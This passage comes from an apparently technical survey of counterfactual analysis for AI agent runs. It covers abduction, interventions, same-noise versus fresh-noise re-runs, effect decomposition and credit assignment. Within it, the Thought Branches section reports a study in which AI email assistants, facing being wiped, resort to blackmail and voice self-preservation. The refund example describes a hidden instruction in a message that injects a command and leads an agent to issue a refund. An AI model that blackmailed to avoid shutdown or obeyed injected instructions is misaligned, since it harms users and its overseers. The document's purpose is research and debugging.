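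### Candidate outcomes with a guarantee

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) provides a guarantee for a system with a language-model agent. The operator of a mobile network writes a request in ordinary language. The agent turns it into settings for a base station, the network runs with those settings, and the agent reports the resulting speeds and delays. The counterfactual question is what the report would have contained if the operator had worded the request differently.

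The system has two kinds of exogenous state. One is the random sampling inside the language model, which the system generates itself and can therefore keep. The other is the condition of the network, including how radio signals faded and when users sent data. Farzaneh and colleagues infer this part with a simulator of the network. They run the simulator many times with different settings and random conditions, and train a small neural network on the results to work backwards. Given the settings and the measured performance, it returns a probability distribution over the conditions, which they call a neural posterior. To answer a question, they:

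1. draw one set of network conditions from this distribution;
2. give the agent the new request, with its original sampling noise, to obtain new settings;
3. run the simulator with those settings under the inferred conditions;
4. have the agent write its report on the result.

In the tests, a detailed emulator stood in for the real network, and the simulator was a simplified version of it. Farzaneh and colleagues could therefore obtain true counterfactuals by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed and the new request. They compared their method with a fresh run of the emulator, which used the new request under different random conditions. Over 100 test cases, the average error in users' data speeds was 0.15 with abduction and 0.28 with the fresh run. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. A language model acting as judge found the report from abduction closest to the true one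 in 92 cases. In these tests, roughly recovering the original conditions in a simplified simulator gave more accurate results than running the detailed emulator under different conditions.

Each draw from the posterior gives one candidate report, so the system draws repeatedly and collects a set of candidates to express the remaining uncertainty. It keeps each report that has a high enough quality score and is not too similar to those already in the set, and it stops drawing once the best score passes a threshold. The set "misses" if a judge accepts none of its reports as a correct description of the true counterfactual.

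Farzaneh and colleagues choose the thresholds with calibration cases for which they know the true counterfactual. For each combination of thresholds they count the misses, N out of n cases, and compute the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were ε:

p = Σ C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to N

The method keeps only combinations for which p is very small, after correcting for the number tried. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen thresholds have a miss rate of at most ε, where the user picks δ and ε. If no combination passes, the system gives no answer.

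The measured miss rate closely followed the target over 50 random splits of 300 cases into calibration and test halves. With a target of 50%, it stayed slightly below 50% with either 5 or 100 calibration cases, although more cases reduced unnecessary draws. Drawing a fixed number of candidates gave either too many misses or larger sets than the target required.

The guarantee holds even when the abduction is poor, because the calibration cases show how often the sets miss. With a poor simulator, the system has to draw more candidates before it finds an acceptable one. But the guarantee covers the average over many questions of the same kind, so a particular set may still miss. It also requires true counterfactuals, which an emulator can provide but a physical network cannot, because nobody can make the radio signals fade the same way twice.

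### When an outcome identifies its noise

Without true counterfactuals to calibrate against, we can rely on a counterfactual answer only if the data determine it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) illustrates the problem with three equations, which we can read as running times. Method A takes between 0 and 1 hour and method B between 1 and 2 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. The noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. A run with A took 0.8 hours.

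| Model | Time with A | Time with B | Inferred U | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | 1 + U | 0.8 | 1.8 hours |
| 2 | 1 − U | 2 − U | 0.2 | 1.8 hours |
| 3 | U | 2 − U | 0.8 | 1.2 hours |

All three models fit the same data. Models 1 and 2 give different values of U but the same result for B, so they differ only in how they label the noise. In both, a run that is slower than 80% of runs with A would also have been slower than 80% of runs with B. In model 3, conditions that slow down a run with A would speed up a run with B.

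If we know that the outcome is strictly monotone in the noise (it always rises with the noise or always falls with it), and that the direction is the same for both methods, then the answer is 1.8 hours. Model 3 is ruled out because its direction differs between the methods. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) explains that a strictly monotone equation can be inverted, so abduction gives a single value of the noise. A shared direction is plausible when the noise is the load on a machine, since a busy machine slows most programs. It is much less plausible for a random seed, because there is no reason why a higher seed should make every method slower.

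Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, ask what can replace this condition in robotics, where the same small disturbance may push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if a fixed one-to-one mapping pairs their noise values so that paired values have matching probabilities and produce the same outcome in every context. Models 1 and 2 above are isomorphic, with U in one paired with 1 − U in the other. Tan and colleagues prove that isomorphic models give the same answer to every counterfactual question.

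They also show that two models that fit the same data are isomorphic if they meet two conditions. In each fixed context, every noise value must lead to a different outcome, so that the outcome reveals the noise. The translation between the models' noise values must also be the same in every context. Invertibility alone is not enough. Suppose one model sets Y = U, while another sets Y = U when X is positive and Y = −U when X is negative. If U follows a normal distribution centred on zero, flipping its sign does not change the distribution of the data, so both models fit equally well. But if we observe X = 1 and Y = y and ask what Y would have been had X been −1, the first model gives y and the second gives −y.

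These conditions specify what an analyst needs to know, but data cannot confirm that they hold. When the noise is continuous, an analyst can always construct a second model by rearranging the noise values in one context and leaving them unchanged in another. The second model fits the data equally well, so only knowledge of the mechanism can rule it out.

Tan and colleagues also trained a system, CausalInverter, to detect reversals of direction. On artificial data with abrupt reversals, its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for three methods without this ability. The results on simulated robot tasks were mixed. CausalInverter and two ordinary predictors all correctly predicted whether a door would open in all 32 test cases, though CausalInverter was more consistent than one of them when the experiment was repeated. In a pushing task where reversals were rare, its success predictions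 were right 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

Many outcomes in an agent run take only a few values, so they can't be inverted to recover the exact noise. If a test passes, we learn only that the noise was on the passing side of some threshold. Tan and colleagues give a physical example in which an object sticks if a hidden number between 0 and 1 is below a limit set by the robot's action, and slips otherwise. Suppose the limit was 0.5 for the original action and would have been 0.3 for the alternative, and the object stuck. The hidden number was then between 0 and 0.5, so the object would have stuck under the alternative with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If a log showed that the number was 0.4, we would know that the object would have slipped.

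### What more computation cannot settle

*World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, describes abduction as inherently underdetermined because several hidden states may explain the same observations. This ambiguity matters only if those states lead to different counterfactual outcomes, and in that case a larger model or a longer computation cannot resolve it.

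*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a method cannot identify which model gives the right counterfactual answers if it judges models only by how well they predict observed outcomes. In its example, the noise is a random point on a plane, drawn from a round cloud centred on the origin. One model leaves the point where it is, whatever the action, and the other rotates it around the origin by an angle that depends on the action. Rotation doesn't change the shape of the cloud, so both models predict the same distribution of outcomes for every action, and both fit the data perfectly. But they give different answers about where a particular point would have been after a different action.

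De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues get a unique answer for such outcomes by assuming that the mechanism matches noise values to outcomes in the way that moves probability the shortest total squared distance. This extends to several dimensions the idea of keeping a run's rank. The assumption rules out the rotation, so if the real mechanism does rotate the point, the method gives a precise but wrong answer.

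Drawing more samples has the same limit. In the hidden-fault example, a million draws from the posterior would estimate the 57% to several more decimal places, but the analyst would still not know whether the fault was present. Finding out would require more evidence from the run, such as a checksum showing whether the cache was corrupted.

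## Action: changing one decision and nothing else

After abduction has recovered the conditions of the original run, the second step, action, changes one decision under those same conditions. The analyst must specify which variable to set, what value to give it, and which later variables may respond, because "had the agent decided otherwise" is too vague.

In the Apollo simulation, the agent's choice of method ruled out an adaptive grid. To ask what would have happened with an ordinary solver, we have to pick one of several and decide what happens to the grid. If the grid stays as it was, we are asking how an ordinary solver would have performed on a grid designed for a different method. If the agent may choose the grid again, it might pick an adaptive one, and the simulation could end differently.

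*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) states that an intervention can affect only descendants of the changed variable, the variables that depend on it directly or through others. So "nothing else" means that the analyst changes nothing else by hand, though later variables can still change through their equations. To keep the grid fixed, the analyst has to set it too, which is a second intervention.

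### Five ways to change a step

Shah describes an agent's state before each step as its system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The model draws an action from that state, and a tool returns a result. Each of Shah's five operations changes a different part of this process. In the customer-support example, where a hidden instruction in a message leads the agent to issue a refund, they answer these questions:

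| Operation | Question about the refund |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Would the agent have decided differently if it had decided again? |
| Force an action | What would have followed if the agent had refused? |
| Replace an observation | What if the order lookup had shown that the refund period was over? |
| Edit the context | What if the hidden instruction had not been in the message history? |
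| Swap the policy | Would another model, taking over at this step, have issued the refund? |

After each change, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

Of the five, only forcing an action sets the decision itself to a chosen value. Redrawing keeps the policy and replaces only the random draw, so Shah calls it the "null intervention". If the agent issues the refund in 90% of draws, 90% of redraws repeat the original decision. The average over many redraws shows how much the outcome depended on that one draw, but it is little help in estimating what would have happened if the agent had refused.

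Replacing an observation changes what the agent reads but not the order in the database. If the agent looks up the order again, it may get a conflicting result. To ask what would have happened if the order really had been too old, the analyst also has to change the database.

The timing of a context edit also matters. Suppose the analyst removes the hidden instruction just before the agent decides on the refund. The agent has already looked up the order, perhaps because of that instruction, and the lookup stays in the history. To find out what would have happened if the message had never contained the instruction, the analyst has to remove it at the start and rerun everything after it.

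Swapping the policy shows whether another model could still have avoided the refund from that point, but not what the original agent would have done.

### Forcing another branch of the tree

Toscano and colleagues use a morning routine to illustrate the rules that link choices in GRAFT-ATHENA. In this routine, anyone who takes the bike must wear a helmet. If we force the person to take the bike, the choice of helmet has to change too, but breakfast can stay the same.

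Each rule in the system has a trigger, a target, an effect and the sentence of documentation it came from. The effect either requires the later choice to be in the target set or excludes that set. One rule comes from the manual of Trixi.jl, a program for simulating fluid flow. If the agent picks the equation type MHD-GLM, which describes electrically conducting fluids, it must use either LLF or HLLE, two formulas for the flow between neighbouring grid cells.

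Let π(v) be the probability of option v before the rule applies, and let T be the set of permitted options. The new probabilities are:

π′(v) = π(v) / Σ π(w), summed over w in T, if v is in T

π′(v) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the agent originally picked a different equation type, and that LLF had probability 0.2, HLLE 0.1, and two other formulas 0.4 and 0.3. Forcing MHD-GLM rules out the other two formulas, so LLF now has probability 2/3 and HLLE 1/3. If the original run used one of the excluded formulas, the agent has to choose again. If it used LLF, that choice is still allowed, but the agent might not have made it under the new probabilities, so the analyst has to decide whether to keep it or draw again.

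The system makes its choices in levels, settling every trigger before the choices that depend on it. These dependencies form a graph, and only the choices downstream of the forced branch need to change. Forcing a branch can introduce choices that didn't arise in the original run, and the log has no earlier picks to reuse for these.

The analyst also has to force the branch after the critic's review, or the critic may send it back for another proposal.

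Sometimes the forced branch is inadmissible. Suppose the agent picked MHD-GLM, and an investigator wants to know what would have happened with one of the two excluded formulas. The investigator may report that the system's rules did not allow the agent to make that choice, or may override the rule and run the solver anyway. Overriding the rule is a legitimate intervention because the rules restrict the agent's choices, while the outcome depends on what the code does. The simulation may crash, or it may work because the manual was too cautious. The investigator could also change the equation type to make the formula admissible, but this would change the question to one about a different simulation.

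Forcing a branch could also leave the agent with no options at a later choice. Toscano and colleagues check for this when they build the tree, and the build stops if the rules exclude every option. An investigator may ask about a method that is not in the tree. The system can add new branches, as it did in the Burgers study, where it added 17 nodes for the wave-based solver. The answer would then describe an agent with more options than the original had.

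### Reasons left in the transcript

The dependency graph is complete only if the language model proposes each choice using only the earlier picks that the graph links to that choice, and hints that depend on those picks. A model that reads the whole transcript may use much more. In the Apollo run, the planning record contains a note that adaptive refinement is unavailable and that the grid must be graded in advance. If we force an ordinary solver and leave this note in place, the agent may still build a graded grid for a reason that no longer applies.

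In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how models react to text that does not fit their reasoning. In their main scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. To find the most influential sentences, they cut each trace at every sentence and had the model continue from each cut 100 times.

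Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at the five most influential positions in each trace. Some of these were "off-policy", meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from different models, or from the same model in a different context. For the "on-policy" insertions, they had the model continue from the same point many times and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

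The off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated it. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions.

The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of the on-policy sentences and 25–28% of the off-policy ones. It changed its plan after 67% of the on-policy sentences and 62–65% of the off-policy ones. The off-policy sentences often changed the next few lines without changing the final decision, which suggests the model later returned to its original plan. However, the on-policy sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so plausibility may not fully explain their larger effect.

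An analyst can apply the same method to an agent's decision. The analyst samples the reasoning and the action together from the state just before the decision, and keeps only the draws in which the agent chooses the alternative. If the agent refuses a refund in 2% of draws, each refusal takes 50 draws on average. The transcript of each kept draw contains reasons that fit the new action.

Changing the agent's reasoning as well as its action shows what would have happened if the agent had been persuaded to refuse a refund. Forcing only the action shows what would have happened if the agent had refused against its own reasoning, which is the right question if, for example, a safety filter blocks the refund and the agent has to continue.

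Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, made edits that were deliberately contradictory. He reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, had it generate the remaining steps again, and compared the answers. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the edited step denied that humans are warming the climate, and the agent still reached its original conclusion. (Khanzadeh mentions both a set of 500 questions and an audit of 30 traces, so it is unclear how many cases these percentages cover.)

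Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning on factual questions is mostly "reasoning theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer. That may be true, but the experiment does not establish it. He also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer, and an agent that corrects a false statement is using its written reasoning. The experiment shows that these answers survive an obvious error, not that the original step had no influence. The mathematics results fit this interpretation, because a model is less likely to have the answer to a calculation stored and so is less able to correct the error.

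### What deleting a step measures

If a step is deleted rather than replaced, the agent can produce the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues repeatedly resampled their traces until the content of a sentence stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced each sentence only once, the types of sentence had looked about equally important.

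Replacing a sentence once shows what happens if the model does not write it at that point, but the model may still express the same idea later. To see what happens when the idea is absent throughout, one can keep only the runs where it never returns, although those runs may differ from the others in other ways.

Deletion causes another problem in a team of agents. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way to measure an agent's contribution: replacing its message with an empty one and comparing the results. The other agents would rarely or never receive an empty message in an ordinary run, so part of the measured difference comes from their reaction to it.

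Suppose a planner sends plan A or plan B with equal probability. The team's average score is 0.8 with plan A, 0.6 with plan B and 0.2 with an empty message. Relative to the planner's average of 0.7, plan A has a value of +0.1 and plan B has a value of −0.1. Relative to the empty message, the values are +0.6 and +0.4. Using the empty message as the baseline adds 0.5 to both values, so plan B looks valuable even though sending it lowered the team's expected score from 0.7 to 0.6.

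Chen and colleagues prove that more runs do not reduce this bias. In the example, the bias is the difference between 0.7, the average score with the planner present, and 0.2, the score without it. They also show that the bias is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the range of expected scores over what a later agent might read. The second is the total variation distance between the distributions of what that agent reads with and without the deletion, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. If later agents read the message word for word, this distance is at least 1 minus the probability that the agent would have sent an empty message anyway. For most agents, that probability is close to 0, so the distance is close to 1.

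The bias is the same for every message at one decision point, so deletion still ranks plan A above plan B. But the bias can mislead us when we compare different agents. Suppose a checker's good message leads to a score of 0.9, its bad one to 0.5, and an empty one to 0.7. Under deletion, the good message is worth +0.2, less than the +0.4 for the planner's worse plan.

Chen and colleagues instead sample alternative messages from the agent in exactly the same context and compare them with each other. Deletion is still the right operation for finding out whether the team needs a planner at all.

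### A corrected action or one the agent might have taken

A developer debugging an agent usually wants to know whether a better action would have saved the run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) takes each step of a failed run, prompts a language model for a small correction that would lead to success, and works out the rest of the run with the corrected step. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate was highest for school mathematics problems (52.4%) and lowest for difficult web-search questions (21.9%), where the agent often had not found the information it needed.

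These figures measure how often a well-informed correction can rescue a run. Bonagiri and colleagues try three corrections for each step and count the step as responsible if any of them works. If each correction independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one of the three succeeds 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

The model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer, but is told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the difficult web-search questions and 6 points on a medical browsing benchmark. The rate hardly changed on the mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming tasks. For the two browsing benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Most of these predictions were right in a manual check of 30 repairs from each benchmark, but the check lowered the estimated repair rates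 from 21.9% to 19.9% and from 44.5% to 38.4%.

If correcting a step prevents a failure, that does not show that the original step caused it. In the refund example, correcting the final tool call would prevent the refund, even though the agent had made its decision one step earlier.

It also does not show what the agent would have done with another chance. Shah distinguishes between redrawing an action from the agent's own policy and "oracle substitution", which replaces the action with a known correct one. Suppose a correction makes a failed run succeed, but the agent would choose anything like it only once in 10,000 draws. The failure was avoidable in principle, but it was not bad luck. The developer needs to change the agent, because rerunning it will almost certainly produce the same mistake.

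### Changing the causes of a decision

Every operation so far except the context edit leaves the past unchanged. Another approach is to change the earlier conditions so that the agent would have made the new decision by itself. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) distinguishes it from an intervention, which keeps the real world's background conditions but overrides one causal law. Backtracking keeps all the causal laws and changes the background conditions instead.

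Suppose an agent uses method A for grids of fewer than 100,000 cells and method B for larger ones. Method A takes 0.4 minutes per thousand cells. Method B takes 10 minutes to set up and then 0.2 minutes per thousand cells. In this run, the grid had 80,000 cells, so the agent used A and took 32 minutes. How long would the run have taken with B?

An intervention forces B on the same grid, and the run takes 10 + 16 = 26 minutes. Backtracking looks for conditions under which the agent would have chosen B. The smallest change to the grid that does this is an increase to 100,000 cells, and the run then takes 10 + 20 = 30 minutes.

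There may be several ways to backtrack. If random sampling sometimes makes the agent depart from its rule, we can change only the random draw and keep the 80,000 cells, which gives 26 minutes, the same answer as the intervention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* has a similar example, in which backtracking and intervention agree if only the changed variable's own background term differs.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) chooses among the possibilities by keeping the background conditions as close as possible to the originals. This requires a way to compare unlike changes, such as 20,000 more cells and a different random draw. The analyst can also rule out some changes in advance. *Causality Without Causal Models* shows that holding suitable variables fixed can turn a backtracking question into an ordinary one. In the example, holding the grid size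 fixed is enough.

Backtracking helps explain why an agent made a decision by showing a user what would have had to be different for the agent to choose B. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses it this way to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Backtracking is less suitable for judging whether the decision caused the outcome. In the example, the 30 minutes reflect both the change of method and the larger grid, and only the 26 minutes isolate the effect of the method.

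An investigator can also test how a decision depended on its inputs without tracing the change back through earlier events. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, do this for a simulated crash. A self-driving car entered a junction without the right of way while another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The first car may have been driving reasonably, it may have been reckless, or its program may have been looking for chances to cause a crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. The log fits all three explanations, but two counterfactual questions can distinguish them:

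| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it stay where it was? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Looking for a crash | No | Yes |

The second question tests whether the car would wait for the other one to drive into its path.

The investigator starts from the values in the log and changes some of them. For example, the other car's position might change from 1.376 to 1.250, or to any value between 1.0 and 1.5 except the original. A program called soid translates the car's code into logical formulas and proves whether the car might have stopped in at least one of these situations, or would have stopped in all of them. These proofs require much more computation than ordinary tests. For a large language model, an investigator may have to settle for testing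 a sample of changed inputs, which cannot rule out exceptions.

Judson and colleagues accept a change only if the history before the critical moment stays the same, which excludes backtracking. At that moment, the investigator may "wave a magic wand" and change the inputs in ways that the previous moment could not have produced. For example, the investigator can set a turn signal to off without explaining why the driver never switched it on.

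The second condition is that the car's inputs from its surroundings stay fixed after the change. Judson and colleagues have the car's code but no model of the traffic around it, so they can determine what the car would have decided but not whether the two cars would still have collided. That also depends on how the other driver would have reacted.

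## Prediction: running the changed run forward

Prediction is the last of Pearl's three steps. To find out whether the two cars would still have collided, someone has to run the rest of the scene, including the other driver's reaction. For an AI agent, this means executing everything that follows the changed decision: the agent's later choices, the responses of its tools and whatever produces the outcome.

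The agent's later choices are partly random, so the analyst has to decide whether to reuse the random draws from the original run (a same-noise re-run) or make all the later draws anew (a fresh-noise re-run). This decision can change which step of a failed run appears to have caused the failure.

### Two formulas for the effect of a step

Mahale defines an effect for each kind of re-run. The analyst keeps every action before step k, redraws the action at step k from the agent's own policy, and lets the agent continue. Let a′ be the redrawn action, u* the random draws that later steps used in the original run, and y* the original outcome. Then:

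Fresh-noise effect = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′)] − y*, averaged over a′ and over new draws for all later steps

Same-noise effect = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′), later draws = u*] − y*, averaged over a′ only

Mahale calls these the marginal total effect and the common-random-numbers total effect, and notes that only the latter is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. It concerns the same run under the same exogenous conditions, with one variable changed. The formula still contains an average because the redrawn action can vary. If the analyst instead forces one particular action, re-running with the same noise gives a single outcome, which is what would have happened in that run.

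The expectation in the fresh-noise formula is the average outcome given the history up to step k and the new action. It does not depend on anything the log records about later steps. The original outcome comes in only when we subtract it.

If the log contains evidence about the later draws but not the draws themselves, the analyst can infer their values by abduction, as Farzaneh and colleagues did for mobile network conditions. The result is still a counterfactual, with some uncertainty.

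### A chain of four steps

Mahale compares the two effects on the full version of the earlier retrieval example, which has two extra steps that do nothing:

- Step 0 returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing uses the result.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, which also returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 works like step 0, and nothing uses its result either.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It draws a random number u₃ between 0 and 1, copies the retrieval's value if u₃ is below q, and reverses it otherwise.

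The outcome is y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃. The parameters are q = 0.9 and w = 0.5. The retrieval therefore affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the original run, the four steps returned 0, 1, 1 and 1, with u₃ = 0.770, so the outcome was 1.

With fresh noise, the calculation for each step goes as follows:

- Redrawing step 0 means that the retrieval also runs again and returns 1 only half the time. The tool call then returns 1 half the time as well. The average outcome is 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50.
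- Redrawing step 1 gives the same averages for the retrieval and the tool call, so the effect is again −0.50.
- Redrawing step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1, but the tool call runs again and copies the 1 with probability 0.9. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the effect is −0.05.
- Redrawing step 3 also runs the tool call again with the retrieval at 1, so the effect is −0.05.

If the retrieval and the tool call keep their original noise draws, redrawing step 0 changes nothing later. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time. Since u₃ is still 0.770, the tool call copies whatever the retrieval returns, so the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

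| Step | Role | Fresh-noise effect | Same-noise effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | does nothing | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | does nothing | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The fresh-noise effect of step 0 comes entirely from the luck of the original run, which had the best possible outcome, 1, while the average run gets 0.5. Restarting from any point before the retrieval draws a new retrieval, which is on average less lucky than the original.

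Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 have the same fresh-noise effect, 0.5 − y*, on every run of this chain. An investigator therefore can't separate the two steps by ignoring small effects or by doing more re-runs, which would only estimate the two equal effects more precisely.

### When the decisive step scores zero

The same-noise effect can mislead in the opposite direction. In one run out of ten, u₃ is 0.9 or more and the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, so the retrieval's same-noise effect is 0, the same as for the two steps that do nothing.

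The fresh-noise effect is also 0 because the original outcome happens to equal the average. Mahale found a reversing tool call in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. The cancellation is exact only because the two paths have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weights between 0.2 and 0.8, and none produced a zero.

The zero is correct, in that this run would not have ended differently. But the retrieval did influence the outcome, in two ways that cancelled each other out.

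Redrawing also gives an effect of 0 when the agent's policy always picks the same action at a step, because every redraw repeats the original action. This happens however important the step is. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often redrawing changed the action. The analyst has to force a different action to find out what it would have led to.

### Direct and indirect effects

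We can detect the cancellation by measuring one path at a time. The direct effect of a step is the change in outcome when all later actions stay as they were in the original run:

Direct effect = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′), later actions = original actions] − y*

The indirect effect is the rest of the same-noise effect, the part that comes from later steps responding to the change. Here are both effects for the retrieval, in runs where it originally returned 1:

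| | Tool call copies the value | Tool call reverses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Original outcome | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same-noise effect | −0.50 | 0 |
| Direct effect | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Indirect effect | −0.25 | +0.25 |

In the first column, the tool call stays at 1, so redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.75. In the second, the tool call stays at 0, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

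Holding later actions fixed can yield a run that the agent would rarely produce. For example, if the retrieval returns 0 and we hold the tool call at 1, the tool call would have returned 1 in only about one run in ten. Mahale measured the probability of the held value at 0.097 when the redraw changed the retrieval and 0.899 when it did not. Mahale reports the two separately because their average is always about one half, however reliable the tool call is.

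Holding later actions fixed can give absurd results for an agent that uses language. If we force a refusal in Shah's refund example but keep the later actions as they were, the agent refuses the refund and then issues it anyway. The decision affects the refund only through the next action, so its direct effect is zero. To find out what would have happened, we should let the later actions respond to the changed decision.

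Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. With the chain's outcome changed to y = 0.2a₁ − 0.8a₃ and the same original run, the retrieval has a same-noise effect of +0.30, made up of a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40. The indirect "share" of the effect would then be 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share and amended the plan after noticing the problem. Reporting the two effects separately, with their signs, is better.

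The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because Mahale defines the indirect effect by subtraction. Measuring it separately may give a different number. Suppose a task succeeds only if both the plan and the code are good, and a bad plan always leads to bad code. Both were good in the original run, and changing the plan to a bad one makes the task fail, so the total effect is −1. If we change the plan but keep the good code, the task fails, so the direct effect is −1. If we keep the good plan but use the code that a bad plan would have produced, the task fails again, so the indirect effect also seems to be −1, and the two add up to −2 instead of −1.

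The total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect measured in reverse, starting from the bad plan. If we keep the bad plan but replace its bad code with good code, the task still fails, so the reverse indirect effect is 0. Subtracting that from the direct effect of −1 gives the correct total of −1. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this relationship, which Pearl established in 2001, to groups of agents. It separates the part of an effect that passes through later agents' actions from the part that passes through changes in their environment.

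With several agents, the analyst also has to decide who may respond to whom. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) considers an AI system and a clinician who treat a patient with sepsis. To measure how much of the effect of the AI's first action comes through the clinician, the analyst could have the clinician respond as if the AI's next action had stayed the same, or respond to the next action the AI would have taken after the change. The two methods can give different answers.

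### The latest step that still matters

Shah noticed that redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws the important step after it, and proposed a rule to deal with this. For each step, the analyst redraws the action many times with fresh noise and computes a confidence interval for the effect. The analyst then picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero, which is the last point at which deciding again could have changed the outcome.

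In the refund example, the rule picks the decision rather than the tool call that carries it out, because once the agent has decided on a refund, redrawing the call produces the refund again. Shah also tested the rule on an artificial three-step run in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule picked that step.

Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain. The rule selected the tool call in every run, because the call could have returned something else each time. The retrieval had the largest same-noise effect in 52 runs, so the rule and the same-noise comparison gave different answers in those runs. That leaves eight runs, close to the six in which one would expect the tool call to reverse the value and cancel the retrieval's effect.

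Mahale does not treat this as an error in Shah's rule. A developer who wants to know the last point at which a safeguard could have helped needs that rule, because it identifies where the outcome became settled. The same-noise effect identifies whose action made the difference, which is what an investigator needs to decide whether the retrieval is to blame.

The rule's result also depends on the number of re-runs. In a run where the tool call copied the value, redrawing the call changes the outcome only one time in ten. With 20 redraws, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the outcome never changes, and the rule would then move to an earlier step. That step could be step 2, which has the same fresh-noise effect as the tool call even though it does nothing.

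Some failures need two mistakes, for example a bad decision and a check that misses it. If the analyst keeps one mistake in place, the other looks fully responsible, but if the analyst redraws both, each may look almost irrelevant. Shah's software therefore also computes Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of other steps that keep their original actions. In an artificial run with two such mistakes and one irrelevant step, the values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to nearly the exact total of 0.91.

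Shapley values divide responsibility and do not predict what would have happened. If correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, the counterfactual "the run would have succeeded" is true of each correction, and the two effects need not add up to 1.

### Estimating averages by re-running

Most experiments that re-run language-model agents use fresh noise. Chen and colleagues compare the messages an agent might have sent by the average reward that follows each one. They keep the models and the earlier transcript unchanged and let the rest of the team finish several times after each message.

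They tested this method, C3, on a team of two agents that solves mathematics problems, in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. Ranking the alternative messages using four re-runs of each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 other re-runs (1 would mean an identical order). Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73, so four re-runs were nearly as good as 16. A critic, a model trained to predict the reward without running the team, reached 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

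Rankings were less consistent for longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for each opening message in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the alternatives for the first message hardly differed in average value, so there was little to rank. But a message that makes almost no difference on average may still have decided the outcome of a particular run, and C3's averages can't show whether it did.

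In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) also found that a model can predict outcomes well and still misestimate the effects of individual actions. In the benchmark, eight firefighting crews and aircraft each choose among 20 actions at every step, and the simulator can return to any moment and continue with a different action. Four trained critics explained about 90% of the variance in the team's results, but the effects they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times larger than those Moghaddasi measured by re-running the simulation.

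One reason is that random gusts of fire change the result far more than any single action does, so a critic can predict the result well while being wrong about the action. Moghaddasi reduced this noise by comparing all 20 actions under the same 16 sets of random draws. Even so, 256 re-runs per action were too few to rank the actions for the one critic tested at that number.

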